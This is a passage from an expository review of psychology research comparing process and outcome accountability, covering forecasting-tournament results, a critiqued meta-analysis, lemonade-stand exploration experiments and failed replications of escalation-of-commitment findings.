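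Some of Sluga's participants saw phones on which two of the four features had no effect on popularity. Sluga found no evidence that process accountability did harm here, although the experiment with Robert might suggest it would. Feedback may explain the difference. Sluga's participants learned the right answer after every prediction, so they had a chance to discover that colour didn't matter, whereas nobody told participants in the other experiment how Robert's grades turned out. Even so, Sluga's participants were bad at saying afterwards which features were useless.

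Two other experiments, one in Berlin and one in Basel, found no benefit. People learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. They made 250 estimates with feedback, then judged new bugs without it. For 20 randomly chosen estimates out of the first 250, some participants had to write a justification good enough for another person to arrive at the same number.

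In Berlin, 144 people did a version of the task in which the correct answer came from multiplying the four features. The researchers expected justification to push people towards weighing the features and so make their estimates less accurate, but it did neither. Recall best explained most people's estimates, whether or not they had to justify them. In Basel, 110 people did an additive version, on which justification should have helped. It made them no more accurate and no more likely to weigh the features. On the new bugs, the results were about eleven times as likely if justification had no effect as if it improved accuracy.

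The justifications were often poor. Only about 70% of those in Berlin and 56% in Basel contained any reasons, rather than just a description of the bug. People who wrote better justifications were not noticeably better at the task in either city. Justifying an estimate made people slightly less confident in it, so they may have had second thoughts, but these didn't lead them to a better strategy.

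De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability, whereas the Berlin and Basel researchers' phone experiments compared it with no accountability. Both sets of results would make sense if outcome accountability harms performance and process accountability has no effect. The students who dropped the 70% rule would fit this explanation too. But De Langhe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged on process did better on additive tasks than people who weren't accountable.

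The comparison is also complicated because the bug researchers paid everyone for accuracy. If being paid for results has the same effect as being judged on them, the control group was effectively under outcome accountability. The lack of a difference would then count directly against de Langhe and colleagues, but it would not if the effect of accountability depends on social evaluation.

The pressure to justify was probably also weaker. Writing a few explanations for an anonymous reader, with a chance of winning a €50 voucher, is less daunting than being interviewed about one's strategy. De Langhe and colleagues also had students sign a form allowing the researchers to share each student's score with other participants and instructors. Rerunning the bug experiment with an interview and a group judged on results would be easy, and it would show which of these differences matters.

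### Looking in the right places

On the phone task, people can see all the information about each phone, but in most jobs they also have to decide which information to look at. Dalla Via, Perego and van Rinsum (2018) recorded people's eye movements while they made an investment decision, in *How accountability type influences information search processes and decision quality*. Van Rinsum (2020) describes the experiment in *How to improve project funding decisions*. Eighty-three students played a manager at a clothing retailer that had tried longer opening hours for a year. They saw the results of the trial and chose how much to invest in continuing, from nothing to €100,000. A correct analysis gave an investment of €52,000.

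Students judged on results knew that only how close their answer came to the best one would count. Students judged on process had to justify their decision in writing and knew that the quality of their reasoning would count. Half of each group also received a diagram of how the company's measures affect one another, for instance how punctual deliveries satisfy customers, which then raises income.

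Of the students judged on results, 5% chose €52,000 without the diagram and about 30% chose it with the diagram. Of those judged on process, 33% chose it. With 83 students in four groups, 5% is probably one person, so these percentages could easily have come out differently. The eye movements suggest that process accountability helped because students who had to justify themselves searched the information more thoroughly. This differs from what Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found, perhaps because a company report gives people more to search.

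Dalla Via and colleagues found that the diagram did not improve the decisions of students judged on process, and that it made them search less. It seems to have had much the same effect as process accountability, by directing attention to the figures that mattered. A company that wants to judge managers on results might therefore get some of the benefits of process accountability by laying out the facts better for them.

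This result also complicates the distinction between additive and configural tasks. Process accountability helped with the investment problem even though, according to van Rinsum, the effects in it were not linear and investing more than €52,000 would start to lose money. The students had the relevant figures and could work out the answer, whereas students predicting phone sales had to infer a hidden curve from examples shown one at a time. So process accountability may help with complicated relationships that people can reason out, but not with those they can only learn intuitively.

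Process accountability may even hurt when people need a sudden insight. Sluga mentions research by Eskenazi in which people under process accountability did worse than unaccountable people on remote associates problems, where the task is to find a word that links several others. Systematic thinking may be the wrong approach to such problems. Some predictions also turn out best with very little thought. Sluga found preliminary signs that people judged on results adapt faster when the best strategy is to ignore most of the information, which is hard to defend in an interview.

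### The meta-analysis of nine experiments

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments from seven articles. It reports each result as a standardised difference, which is the average score of people judged on process minus the average score of people judged on results, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive number means that people judged on process did better.

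The average effect over all nine tasks was −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.03, so neither kind of accountability was clearly better. But Sharon and colleagues found effects in opposite directions when they divided the tasks by complexity. On the three simpler tasks the average was 0.96, which would put a typical person judged on process ahead of about 83% of those judged on results. On the six more complex tasks it was −0.48, in favour of judging results.

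They explain this by the limits of people's mental resources. Process accountability makes people examine a task more closely, which helps when the task is simple and overwhelms them when it is complex. Their claim goes further than that of de Langhe and colleagues, who found that process accountability loses its advantage on configural tasks but did not find that outcome accountability does better there. The overload explanation also differs from the theory of weighing, and the two make opposite predictions about a task with twenty features that simply add up. Such a task is complex because there is so much to keep track of, but weighing is still the right approach. Overload therefore predicts that process accountability will do harm, while the theory of weighing predicts that it will help. Nobody seems to have tested this.

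The results of the nine experiments vary far more than chance allows. Sharon and colleagues measure this with a statistic called *Q*, which should be about 8 if nine experiments all estimate the same effect. It was 180. They convert it into a percentage:

*I*² = (*Q* − 8) / *Q* = (180 − 8) / 180 ≈ 96%.

Roughly speaking, 96% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average result describes none of the experiments very well. Task complexity explains little of the disagreement, since the figure was still 84% among the simple tasks and 92% among the complex ones.

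Complexity is also hard to rate. Two doctoral candidates in nursing scored each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects: how many actions it involves, how much coordination these need, and how much the task changes along the way. They agreed closely, but some of their ratings are odd. They rated inventing new products the simplest of the nine tasks, with zero on every aspect. Sharon and colleagues say that a task counted as complex if its average score was 2 or 3, but no task scored above 1 on any aspect, so this rule would make all nine simple. They evidently used the total score instead. Two tasks from the same article, both about predicting job applicants' performance, ended up in opposite groups because their totals differed by one point.

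The table of experiments also contains errors. It lists two sessions of a computer simulation by Davis and colleagues. The first has 44 and 46 participants. The second has 207 and 215, the same numbers as a forecasting tournament a few rows above. The rows add up to 1,362 participants, but the article reports 1,080. Using 44 and 46 for both sessions gives 1,030, which still doesn't match. The row for Brtek and Motowidlo has 80 people judged on results and none judged on process, which would make a comparison impossible. The Davis error probably didn't affect the analysis, because the confidence interval for complex tasks is about as wide as one would expect with 90 people in that session, and too wide for 422.

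The treatment of the phone experiments is more worrying. Sharon and colleagues include only one of the three, apparently the second, and count it as complex, although half of its students did the additive task. They list 43 people judged on results and 44 judged on process. Judging by De Langhe's statistics, the same numbers of students did the additive task (43) and the configural task (44). This may be a coincidence, or the analysis may have compared the two tasks instead of the two kinds of accountability.

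Some of the signs may also be wrong. Lower scores are better in three of the six complex experiments, which measured prediction errors for the phones, costs in a negotiation, and errors in the forecasting tournament. Sharon and colleagues do not mention reversing these scores. If they did not reverse them, every advantage for process accountability in those experiments counted as an advantage for outcome accountability. The phone experiment gives some reason to suspect this, because people judged on process did better on one of its tasks and about equally well on the other, so it shouldn't pull the average towards outcome accountability.

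Even if the calculations are right, complexity may not always be what matters. Sluga notes that outcome accountability has done better than process accountability when people had to follow a procedure that didn't suit the task. A standard procedure is more likely to be wrong for a complex task, and people judged on process may then do badly because they follow the procedure, not because the task overwhelms them.

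None of the nine experiments involved nurses, although Sharon and colleagues rely on them to recommend outcome accountability for hospital wards and intensive care. Most participants were students doing a single short task. The main exception is the forecasting tournament, which supplied about half of the participants in the complex group. The finding that judging results works better on complex tasks therefore depends heavily on how the tournament's forecasters did.

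## Learning from results over ten months of forecasting

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, so people judged on results had little time to learn from those results. The forecasting tournament in the meta-analysis ran for ten months. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) report in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* that forecasters judged on results were more accurate than those judged on process, and that their lead grew over time.

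### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, sponsored a contest among five research teams to find better ways to predict world events. In its fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015, one team ran an experiment on accountability with its forecasters. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before the new year, or whether Ebola would reach the European Union by June. They gave probabilities, could write down their reasons, and could change their forecasts until the question closed. They were unusually keen and educated. Nearly all had a degree, and 39% had taken part the year before.

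Everyone first took a 90-minute online course in a set of guidelines called CHAMPS KNOW, in which each letter stands for a piece of advice. The C stands for comparison classes. Before estimating whether a president will fall from power, for example, a forecaster should find out how often presidents in similar positions have fallen. Other letters stand for revising forecasts as news comes in, reviewing past mistakes, and learning the rules of the institutions involved.

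The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of accountability. They told forecasters under outcome accountability that only their accuracy would count. They told those under process accountability that only the quality of their forecasting process would count, and that bad luck on a question could not hurt their score. Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and process each counted for half. About a third of the forecasters worked alone and the rest in teams, but this made no noticeable difference to the effects of accountability.

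### Putting a number on good process

To judge people on process for ten months, the researchers built a score from 0 to 100. Half of the points were for behaviour and half were for other people's opinions.

For the behavioural half, the researchers searched the previous three years of data for habits that went with accuracy and chose four: how many forecasts a person made per question, how many links she put in her written reasons, how often she clicked on news stories on the tournament's website, and how many of her own comments she considered especially useful. Forecasters in teams were also scored on a few other habits, such as how many upvotes they gave to teammates' comments. The researchers weighted the measures equally and scaled the totals so that the lowest scorer got 0 and the highest got 50. Forecasters knew roughly how the scoring worked, but not which habits counted.

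For the other half, forecasters from outside the experiment rated the comments from 1 to 5, based on how much a comment helped with their own forecasts and how insightfully it applied the training. They did not see the writer's name or probability, and each comment had about eleven raters on average. After correcting for harsh and lenient raters, the researchers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 50 as well.

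The behavioural half could lead forecasters to revise more often without understanding more. In earlier years, people who revised often were more accurate, but they weren't scored on it and may have done it because they followed the news closely and understood it. Keeping the exact measures secret makes forecasters less likely to revise just for the score, but it also makes it harder for them to work out how to improve.

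Good ratings are harder to earn with empty effort, because a rater who is about to make her own forecast knows the subject and has a reason to care whether a comment is right. In this respect the raters resemble the audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. But the forecasters had taken the same course as the raters, so they knew what the raters had learned to look for.

### Scoring a forecast

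The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. In the version they used, it adds up the squared errors for all the possible answers to a question. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that North Korea will test a long-range missile by June at 25%, and so the chance that it won't at 75%. If there is no test, her score is

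(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

If there is a test, the score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

The score rewards people for reporting what they believe. If the forecaster thinks "no test" is 75% likely and says so, her average score will be 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. If she rounds up to certainty, she will score 0 three times out of four and 2 the rest of the time, which averages 0.5. Reporting 50% also gives her 0.5.

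Each forecast counted for every day that it stood. If a question is open for 30 days and the forecaster raises "no test" from 75% to 90% after 20 days, she scores 0.125 on each of the first 20 days and 0.02 on each of the last 10, for an average of 0.09. Forecasters therefore get better scores by updating early, as long as they update in the right direction.

### Results beat process

To compare the groups, the researchers averaged each group's probabilities every day and scored the average as one person's forecast.

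| Group | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.277 |
| Hybrid accountability | 0.297 |
| Process accountability | 0.330 |
| Recruited separately: outcome accountability | 0.282 |
| Recruited separately: no accountability | 0.411 |

The gap between outcome and process accountability is real but modest. On questions with two possible answers, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a 63% probability would score about 0.277, compared with about 0.330 for one who always gave it 59%.

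The gap was smaller still between individual forecasters. People judged on process scored 0.018 worse on average, which is no more than about a third of the gap between the groups' averaged forecasts. When the researchers measured plain distance from the truth instead of squared distance, they found no clear difference. Hybrid forecasters did about as well as those judged on results. Groups can differ more than their members do because averaging cancels errors only when people make different ones. If process accountability made people think more alike, it would mainly hurt the averaged forecasts, but Chang and colleagues do not test this.

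The difference also took time to appear. On questions early in the season, individuals judged on process were about as accurate as those judged on results. By the end, the statistical model implies a gap of about 0.04. A study that stopped in September might have found no difference, which is a good reason to be careful with hour-long experiments.

Learning over the season may explain only part of the gap between the group averages. The gap also widened while each question was open, and by more than it widened from early questions to late ones. So people judged on results seem to have been better at keeping up with events, apart from any general skill they picked up. That is surprising, because the process score rewarded frequent revision.

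The most troublesome alternative explanation is that the two groups received different feedback. People judged on results received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month, while people judged on process received a score once a month. For the first three months, the process group's feedback on comments consisted of examples of good comments rather than ratings of their own. They learned how their questions turned out, so they could have worked out how well they were doing, but they got no detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. Outcome accountability may have helped because people were answerable for results or because they saw their scores more often, and either would make the gap between the groups grow.

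Somewhat more people also dropped out under process accountability. Among those working alone, 78% of people under process accountability stayed to the end, compared with 86% under outcome accountability. If the less committed people left, process accountability may have looked better than it was.

The score of 0.411 for people with no accountability is harder to interpret than the others. These people had heard about the tournament through the media, used a separate platform, faced fewer entry requirements and received no training or feedback. Chang and colleagues warn that they were not randomly assigned to go unaccountable, but elsewhere describe random assignment within the separately recruited group. Either way, the fairest comparison is with the score of 0.282 for people who were recruited the same way and judged on results. The large difference between these scores could come from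 feedback as easily as from accountability. Comparing 0.411 with the process group's 0.330 is a riskier basis for concluding that process accountability is much better than none.

Training probably does not explain the 0.411. The researchers also judged a group on results who had not taken the course, and its average forecast scored 0.269, about the same as the trained group's 0.277. Chang and colleagues defend their process score partly by pointing out that the guidelines had improved accuracy in earlier years, but in this comparison the guidelines made no difference, at least to the group's average. If so, people under process accountability were working to apply advice that did little for people already trying hard to be accurate.

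The experiment also tested only one version of each kind of accountability. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a defender of process accountability can always object that the guidelines were too vague or the feedback too slow, and they suggest that detailed feedback on each guideline might have helped. Still, they had more evidence for their process score than most employers could offer for theirs.

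### More persuasive but no more accurate

People judged on process did do better in one way, as their comments more often led outside forecasters to change their own forecasts. This happened 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for comments by hybrid forecasters and 8.2% for comments by people judged on results. The difference between 10.6% and 8.2% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Readers who changed their forecasts moved in the right direction 85% of the time. Process accountability made people's comments more likely to change a reader's forecast, but the average improvement when a forecast changed was about the same whichever group the comment came from.

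Readers were better off with the more persuasive comments. Out of 1,000 readings, comments written under process accountability would lead to about 106 revisions, some 90 of them improvements, compared with about 82 revisions and 70 improvements for comments written under outcome accountability. If the extra persuasion had come from style rather than substance, the extra revisions should have been worse than the rest and lowered the average, and there is no sign that they did.

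Chang and colleagues think that people who must defend their reasoning make more effort to put what they know into words. Someone with a feel for Russian politics may forecast well without being able to say why, but other people can't use that knowledge unless it is explained. This would explain why process accountability helped readers without helping writers.

The improvement figures may overstate how much the comments helped, though. Forecasts generally got better as a question approached its closing date, because the news made the answer clearer. Readers who revised after seeing a comment may also have been catching up on the news, and the comment may have done little more than remind them to update. That would also explain why the size of the improvement didn't depend on who wrote the comment.

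The result does show that people can give good explanations without having good judgement. The forecasters whose reasons persuaded the most readers were in the least accurate of the three groups, even though those readers had trained in forecasting and were using the comments to make their own forecasts. A supervisor who read only the comments would probably have ranked the groups in the wrong order.

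### Playing safe

Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first and hurt later. Guidelines protect beginners from common mistakes, while beginners who are only told to get results may flounder. Over time, though, they expected people judged on process to become too attached to the guidelines, because a forecaster who follows them can defend a failed prediction by saying she did everything she was supposed to. People judged on results don't have that excuse, so they must keep looking for something that works.

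The later disadvantage appeared without the early advantage, but the tournament gives little direct evidence that conformity caused it. In all three groups, people who reported using the guidelines more often made better forecasts, and the relationship was equally strong in each. If following the guidelines too closely were the problem, the relationship should have been weaker in the process group. Advice such as "go back over your mistakes" is also hard to follow too closely. A simpler explanation is that people spent their time on what earned them points, and writing helpful comments took time that could have gone into forecasting.

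The better evidence for conformity comes from the laboratory. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) had people learn to make predictions from several imperfect clues. People judged on process stuck too closely to the prescribed rules, while those judged on results strayed from them too much.

Which mistake is worse depends on how accurate the rule is. Suppose a rule picks the right one of two options 70% of the time, and its errors are unpredictable. A person who always follows it will be right 70% of the time, while a person who overrules it at random in 30% of cases will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Roughly the same thing happened to the students who abandoned the 70% rule for predicting honours degrees. If circumstances change and the rule is right only 40% of the time, the person who always follows it will be right 40%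 of the time and the person who overrules it at random will be right 46% of the time. Someone who notices the change and does the opposite of what the rule recommends will be right 60% of the time.

Patil and colleagues likewise conclude that the benefits of process accountability depend on how effective the prescribed rules are and how much chance affects the result. The benefits also depend on the surrounding group. In two further studies, self-focused norms reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, and other-focused norms reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability.

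Supervisors may also want conformity. In a field study of supervisors, *Systemic incongruity* (Patil, 2014) found that those who worked with process accountability in a collectivist culture preferred employees who conformed, while those who worked with outcome accountability in an individualist culture preferred employees who deviated. If employees can tell what their supervisor prefers, they have another reason to act that way.

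### When judging the process encourages people to explore

Other researchers have found almost the opposite. *What I do or how I do it* (2021) presents two surveys and an experiment on exploration (trying new ways of doing things) as opposed to exploitation (refining existing ones). The studies start from the idea that outcome accountability makes people cautious, because a familiar method gives predictable results and a new one may fail. Someone who has to explain her method can't just point to past results, so she has a reason to look at alternatives.

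In the two surveys, of 361 and 438 working people, those who felt more accountable for how they worked also reported more exploration. The correlations were weak, at 0.22 and 0.13, and surveys like these can't show what causes what. For example, having a varied job may lead people both to explore more and to have to explain more of how they work.

The experiment is more informative. Students ran a virtual lemonade stand for twenty rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar content and lemon content. They saw their profit after every round. In a letter to the students, the previous manager described settings that had worked fairly well for him and said he had never tried another location. A round counted as exploration if a student moved to a new location or made sizeable changes to the other settings.

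Of the 211 students in the analysis, those who expected to justify only their profits explored least. At any point in the game, having to justify profits made students about 1.5 times as likely to stop exploring for good, while having to justify a strategy made them about 0.6 times as likely. But students who had to justify only their strategy did not explore significantly more than students who had to justify nothing. Having to justify a strategy mostly made a difference for students who also had to justify their profits. The experiment therefore shows that judging people on their methods can undo the caution that comes from judging them on results, but not that it makes them more adventurous than they would be if left alone.

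Even so, this conflicts with the account of the tournament, in which outcome accountability is supposed to free people to experiment. Process accountability may discourage exploration only where there is a settled best practice to conform to, which would resolve the conflict. The tournament had guidelines, whereas the students at the lemonade stand had a description of what someone else had done but no instructions for continuing.

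### Adding a recommended method

*It ain't what you do it's the way that you do it* (Verwaeren, 2017) tested this explanation directly, using the same lemonade stand. In the letter, the previous manager told all the students that the decision was now theirs, and advised half of them to keep making small adjustments to sugar, fruit and price. The table shows how many of the first five rounds students spent exploring, on average.

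| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on results | 3.62 | 3.32 |
| Judged on process | 3.74 | 2.75 |

The recommendation led students judged on process to give up about one in five of their rounds of exploration. Students judged on results explored about 0.3 fewer rounds, a drop that could easily be due to chance. This pattern fits Tetlock's acceptability heuristic. Exploring less probably reduced the profits of students judged on process, because students who explored more tended to earn more.

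The evidence is not strong. The analysis covers 153 students in four groups, and the difference between 1 and 0.3 is barely statistically significant. The pattern was similar over all twenty rounds but could easily be due to chance. Verwaeren focuses on the first five rounds because students explored more then than in any later block of five, a reasonable choice, but one made after seeing the data. A survey at a consultancy, also in the thesis, found a similar result. Process accountability was associated with more searching for new approaches only among employees whose work was not routine.

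If the pattern is real, a settled practice explains part of the disagreement. Everyone in the tournament had guidelines, and those judged on process also received monthly examples of how to apply them well. The tournament therefore belongs in the right-hand column of the table, where people judged on results explore more. In the left-hand column, the two groups explore about equally. Taken at face value, this suggests that without guidelines, forecasters judged on process would have matched the others but not outperformed them. Nobody can check this against the tournament, because it had no group judged on process without guidelines.

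The lemonade experiments and the tournament differ in other ways that weaken the comparison. The lemonade experiments measured how much people searched, while the tournament measured how accurate they were. The manager's letter steered students away from something that tended to be profitable, whereas the forecasting guidelines were at worst harmless. Everyone at the lemonade stand saw the profit after every round, so those experiments did not have the difference in feedback that complicates the tournament.

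Results on inventing new products are harder to explain this way. There is no settled method for having an original idea, so process accountability should at least do no harm. Häusser, Frisch and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on idea generation*, asked 147 people to come up with ideas for a product, holding some accountable for their results, some for their process, some for both and some for neither. Outcome accountability reduced the number of ideas, which fits the lemonade experiments. Process accountability made people spend longer on the task. But either kind made the ideas less unusual, and neither affected the quality of the idea people finally chose.

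Häusser and colleagues attribute the loss of originality to stress, which rose under both kinds of accountability. They measured stress but did not vary it separately, so the evidence for this link is at most suggestive. If they are right, people may fall back on ordinary ideas just because they expect to have to explain themselves, even when there is no best practice they could cite in their defense.

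## Persisting with a failing choice, and the failed replications

People often keep spending on projects that are going badly, especially ones they chose themselves. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. An influential experiment from 1992 suggested that process accountability reduces it and that outcome accountability tends to make it worse, which gave employers a reason to judge managers on their methods. Almost thirty years later, another group of researchers repeated the experiment twice and found neither effect.

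### Why people might persist

The standard experiment comes from Barry Staw's 1976 article *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes its procedure. Staw had 240 students make financial decisions for an imaginary company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would get $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, which showed either that the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined, or the reverse. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the divisions.

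Staw needed the students who had not made the first choice as a comparison, because nobody can say how much money a struggling division should get, and giving it more might be the right decision. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) explain in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* that researchers treat people who weren't responsible for the first decision as more or less impartial, and look at how much more the responsible people invest.

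Staw found that students gave the most to a division when they had chosen it themselves and it was doing badly. He attributed this to self-justification. Taking money away from the division would mean admitting that the first $10 million was a mistake, but reviving it with more money would make the first investment look wise. This resembles defensive bolstering, except that the students defended their earlier choice by spending more money on it instead of by arguing for it.

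People may also want to justify themselves to others. Fox and Staw tested this in a 1979 experiment, which Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti describe in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, their summary of a later article by Staw. Participants played administrators, some of whom had insecure jobs or had met resistance to their policy. Those who faced both problems, and so had colleagues ready to point out their mistake, committed most strongly to the failing policy.

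If people escalate because they need to justify their earlier choice, outcome accountability should make escalation worse, because they will be judged more harshly for having been wrong. Process accountability lets a manager justify stopping, because she is judged on her methods. She can say that the first investment was reasonable given what she knew then, and that stopping is reasonable given what she knows now.

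A rival explanation, based on prospect theory rather than justification, is that people take more risks when they see themselves as facing a loss. Someone who made the first investment may see its poor results as a loss and gamble on recovering it, while a newcomer sees only two divisions that need money.

### The 1992 experiment

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to respond to bad news about an investment. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, list six and report how each affected the money people allocated after negative feedback.

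| Technique | Effect on further investment |
|---|---|
| Outlining the pros and cons of each option before deciding | No clear reduction |
| Setting minimum targets that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy | Reduced it |
| Making a bad result less threatening | Reduced it |
| Telling people that their decisions reliably indicate their abilities | No clear reduction |
| Judging people on their decision process | Reduced it |
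| Judging people on their results | Tended to increase it |

Surprisingly, outlining the pros and cons didn't help. If process accountability works by making people think more carefully, then telling them to think carefully should help too. Pala and colleagues conclude that process accountability works mainly by relieving people of the need to justify themselves. But it also requires people to explain themselves to someone, which could increase that need. Pala and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of accountability can encourage accuracy and can also heighten the wish for self-justification. The theory could therefore have explained the opposite result almost as easily.

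Later researchers treated the finding as established. Moser, Wolff and Soucek, in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, call process accountability an important remedy for escalation and cite Simonson and Staw for their first hypothesis. Pala and colleagues use the 1992 results to argue for removing people's worries about justification. But the entry on *Deescalation Strategies* in FORRT's online record of replications lists only one attempt to repeat the experiment, which failed.

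Moser and colleagues' experiment also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of accountability. Participants supervised a struggling trainee and decided at each stage whether to keep him. To create process accountability, the researchers told participants that an expert committee would ask them to explain the quality of their decision-making. They also told participants to gather information carefully and deliberate on the arguments for each option. If these participants give up on the trainee sooner, the advice may be responsible rather than the committee.

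### The replications

In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) wanted to build on the 1992 result by testing what happens when people are accountable for both process and results. In their first experiment, they kept the materials and procedure as close to the original as possible, but neither kind of accountability had the expected effect. They then ran a second experiment with more participants and a stronger accountability manipulation, and again neither kind made a difference.

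Three members of the group also failed to replicate a finding about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A loss-averse person might refuse a coin toss that would win her $110 or cost her $100. Vieider (2009), in *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, reported that people who expected to justify their decisions were less loss averse, and attributed this to greater mental effort. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible. They found no effect of either in two experiments. They then ran a third that closely matched Vieider's, with almost twice as many participants, and again found no effect.

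For the third loss-aversion experiment, Rollwage and colleagues also used a Bayesian test, which compares how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a difference. They report substantial evidence for no difference, which by the usual convention means that the data were at least three times as likely if accountability had no effect as if it had one. Failing to find an effect wouldn't by itself prove that there is none, because noisy data can obscure a small effect.

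Escalation itself has also replicated inconsistently. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects.

In a preregistered study, Dhanda and colleagues repeated Staw's experiment online with 400 Americans. The table shows how much of the $20 million people gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

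| Results of the first investment | Participant made it | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

As in Staw's 1976 study, Dhanda and colleagues' participants gave more to a division they had chosen themselves. But they gave more after good results than after bad ones, whereas Staw's students had done the opposite. Staw had also found that responsibility mattered most when the results were bad, and the replication found no sign of this. If anything, the gap between participants who had chosen the division and those who hadn't was larger after good results ($2.47 million) than after bad ones ($1.42 million). Dhanda and colleagues don't include the $1.42 million gap among the individual comparisons they report as statistically reliable.

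Dhanda and colleagues take the preference for one's own choice as support for self-justification. It is weak support, because someone whose investment has done well has no failure to justify. A simpler explanation is that people who chose a division thought it was the better one and continued to think so, while people who inherited someone else's choice may have preferred the other division from the start. Schultze and colleagues cite earlier work in which such preferences explained part of the effect of responsibility.

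In another of their replications, 568 people imagined betting $10 that a bus would come soon. Some read that they had made the bet themselves, others that a friend had made it and passed it on to them. In the original study, responsibility for the bet accounted for about 14% of the variation in people's willingness to continue, but in the replication it accounted for about 0.1%. It also didn't matter whether people would learn the outcome if they withdrew, although the original researchers had thought fear of regret would keep people betting.

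### Explaining the failure to replicate

Too little pressure on participants doesn't easily explain the results of the new accountability experiments. Simonson and Staw also used a laboratory manipulation when they found the effect in 1992, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried a stronger one after the first had failed. Some of the same researchers also ran the experiment on product ideas, in which both kinds of accountability raised people's stress, so they knew how to make participants feel accountable, at least on a different task. Still, a few sentences about a later evaluation put less pressure on people than a boss does, and this may be why many laboratory studies of accountability find little.

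People may have changed since 1992, or students in one country may differ from students in another. Dhanda and colleagues are wary of this explanation for their own results. Other findings about decisions have been replicated after similar gaps in time and with online participants instead of students. If process accountability reduced escalation only among the kind of students who took part in 1992, the finding would be little use to a company today.

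Another possibility is that participants weren't escalating in the first place, so process accountability had nothing to reduce. The Białek result makes this more plausible, but a lack of escalation wouldn't explain why outcome accountability failed to increase investment. Schulz-Hardt's group has also found the usual effect of responsibility in other experiments, including some by Schultze and colleagues, so its participants do sometimes favour their own failing choices.

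Moser and colleagues suggest that process accountability may take time to work. A supervisor who must justify dismissing a trainee needs evidence, and can only get more by keeping the trainee a little longer. Process accountability might therefore prolong a failing course of action at first. This is a sensible point about real decisions, but it can't explain why a close copy of the 1992 experiment gave a different result from the original.

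That leaves the possibility that the original result was a false positive. Simonson and Staw tested several techniques, which gave chance several opportunities. With six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

Three techniques are much less likely than one to appear to work by chance alone. However, if all three were compared with the same control group, the tests weren't independent. A control group that happened to invest unusually large amounts would make every technique look better than it was. That wouldn't explain why outcome accountability seemed to raise investment, though this was the less definite of the two results. A false positive is probably the best of these explanations, given that two attempts to replicate the finding failed, both by people who had hoped to build on it, but the replications alone can't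 establish this.

Schultze and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that process accountability should have worked. In three experiments, people responsible for a failing investment consulted information for and against it about as evenly as people who weren't responsible, but they judged the information in favour of reinvesting more positively. A reviewer can easily check whether a manager read the unfavourable reports, but it is much harder to check whether she gave them enough weight, and she may not know herself.

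### Which claims lose support

Little support remains for the claims that judging people on process helps them abandon failing projects and that judging them on results makes them persist. Employers also now have little reason to expect accountability to reduce loss aversion. In some experiments, people still persist more when they made the first choice themselves, but the case that they do so because they need to justify that choice is weaker than it was.

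Other claims about accountability do not depend on these experiments, because they have evidence from studies that did not involve a failing investment. Evidence for defensive bolstering also comes from what people wrote in the 1989 experiment after taking a stand on political issues. Evidence for the advantage of process accountability on additive tasks comes from the phone experiments, which have also had replication problems, and evidence for the advantage of outcome accountability in forecasting comes from the tournament.

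Other evidence shows that accountability affects how people invest, but it doesn't restore support for the 1992 finding. According to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, Pitesa and Thau found that people investing on someone else's behalf made fewer self-serving choices when they had to explain their process, and more when they had to explain the expected outcome. That study didn't test whether people persist with a failing choice. *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* (Markman and Tetlock, 2000) compared people judged on process with people judged on results. Those judged on process put less money into investments that had nearly failed and more into investments that had nearly succeeded. Investments that nearly succeeded had still lost, so in that case process accountability made people more willing to put money into a losing investment.

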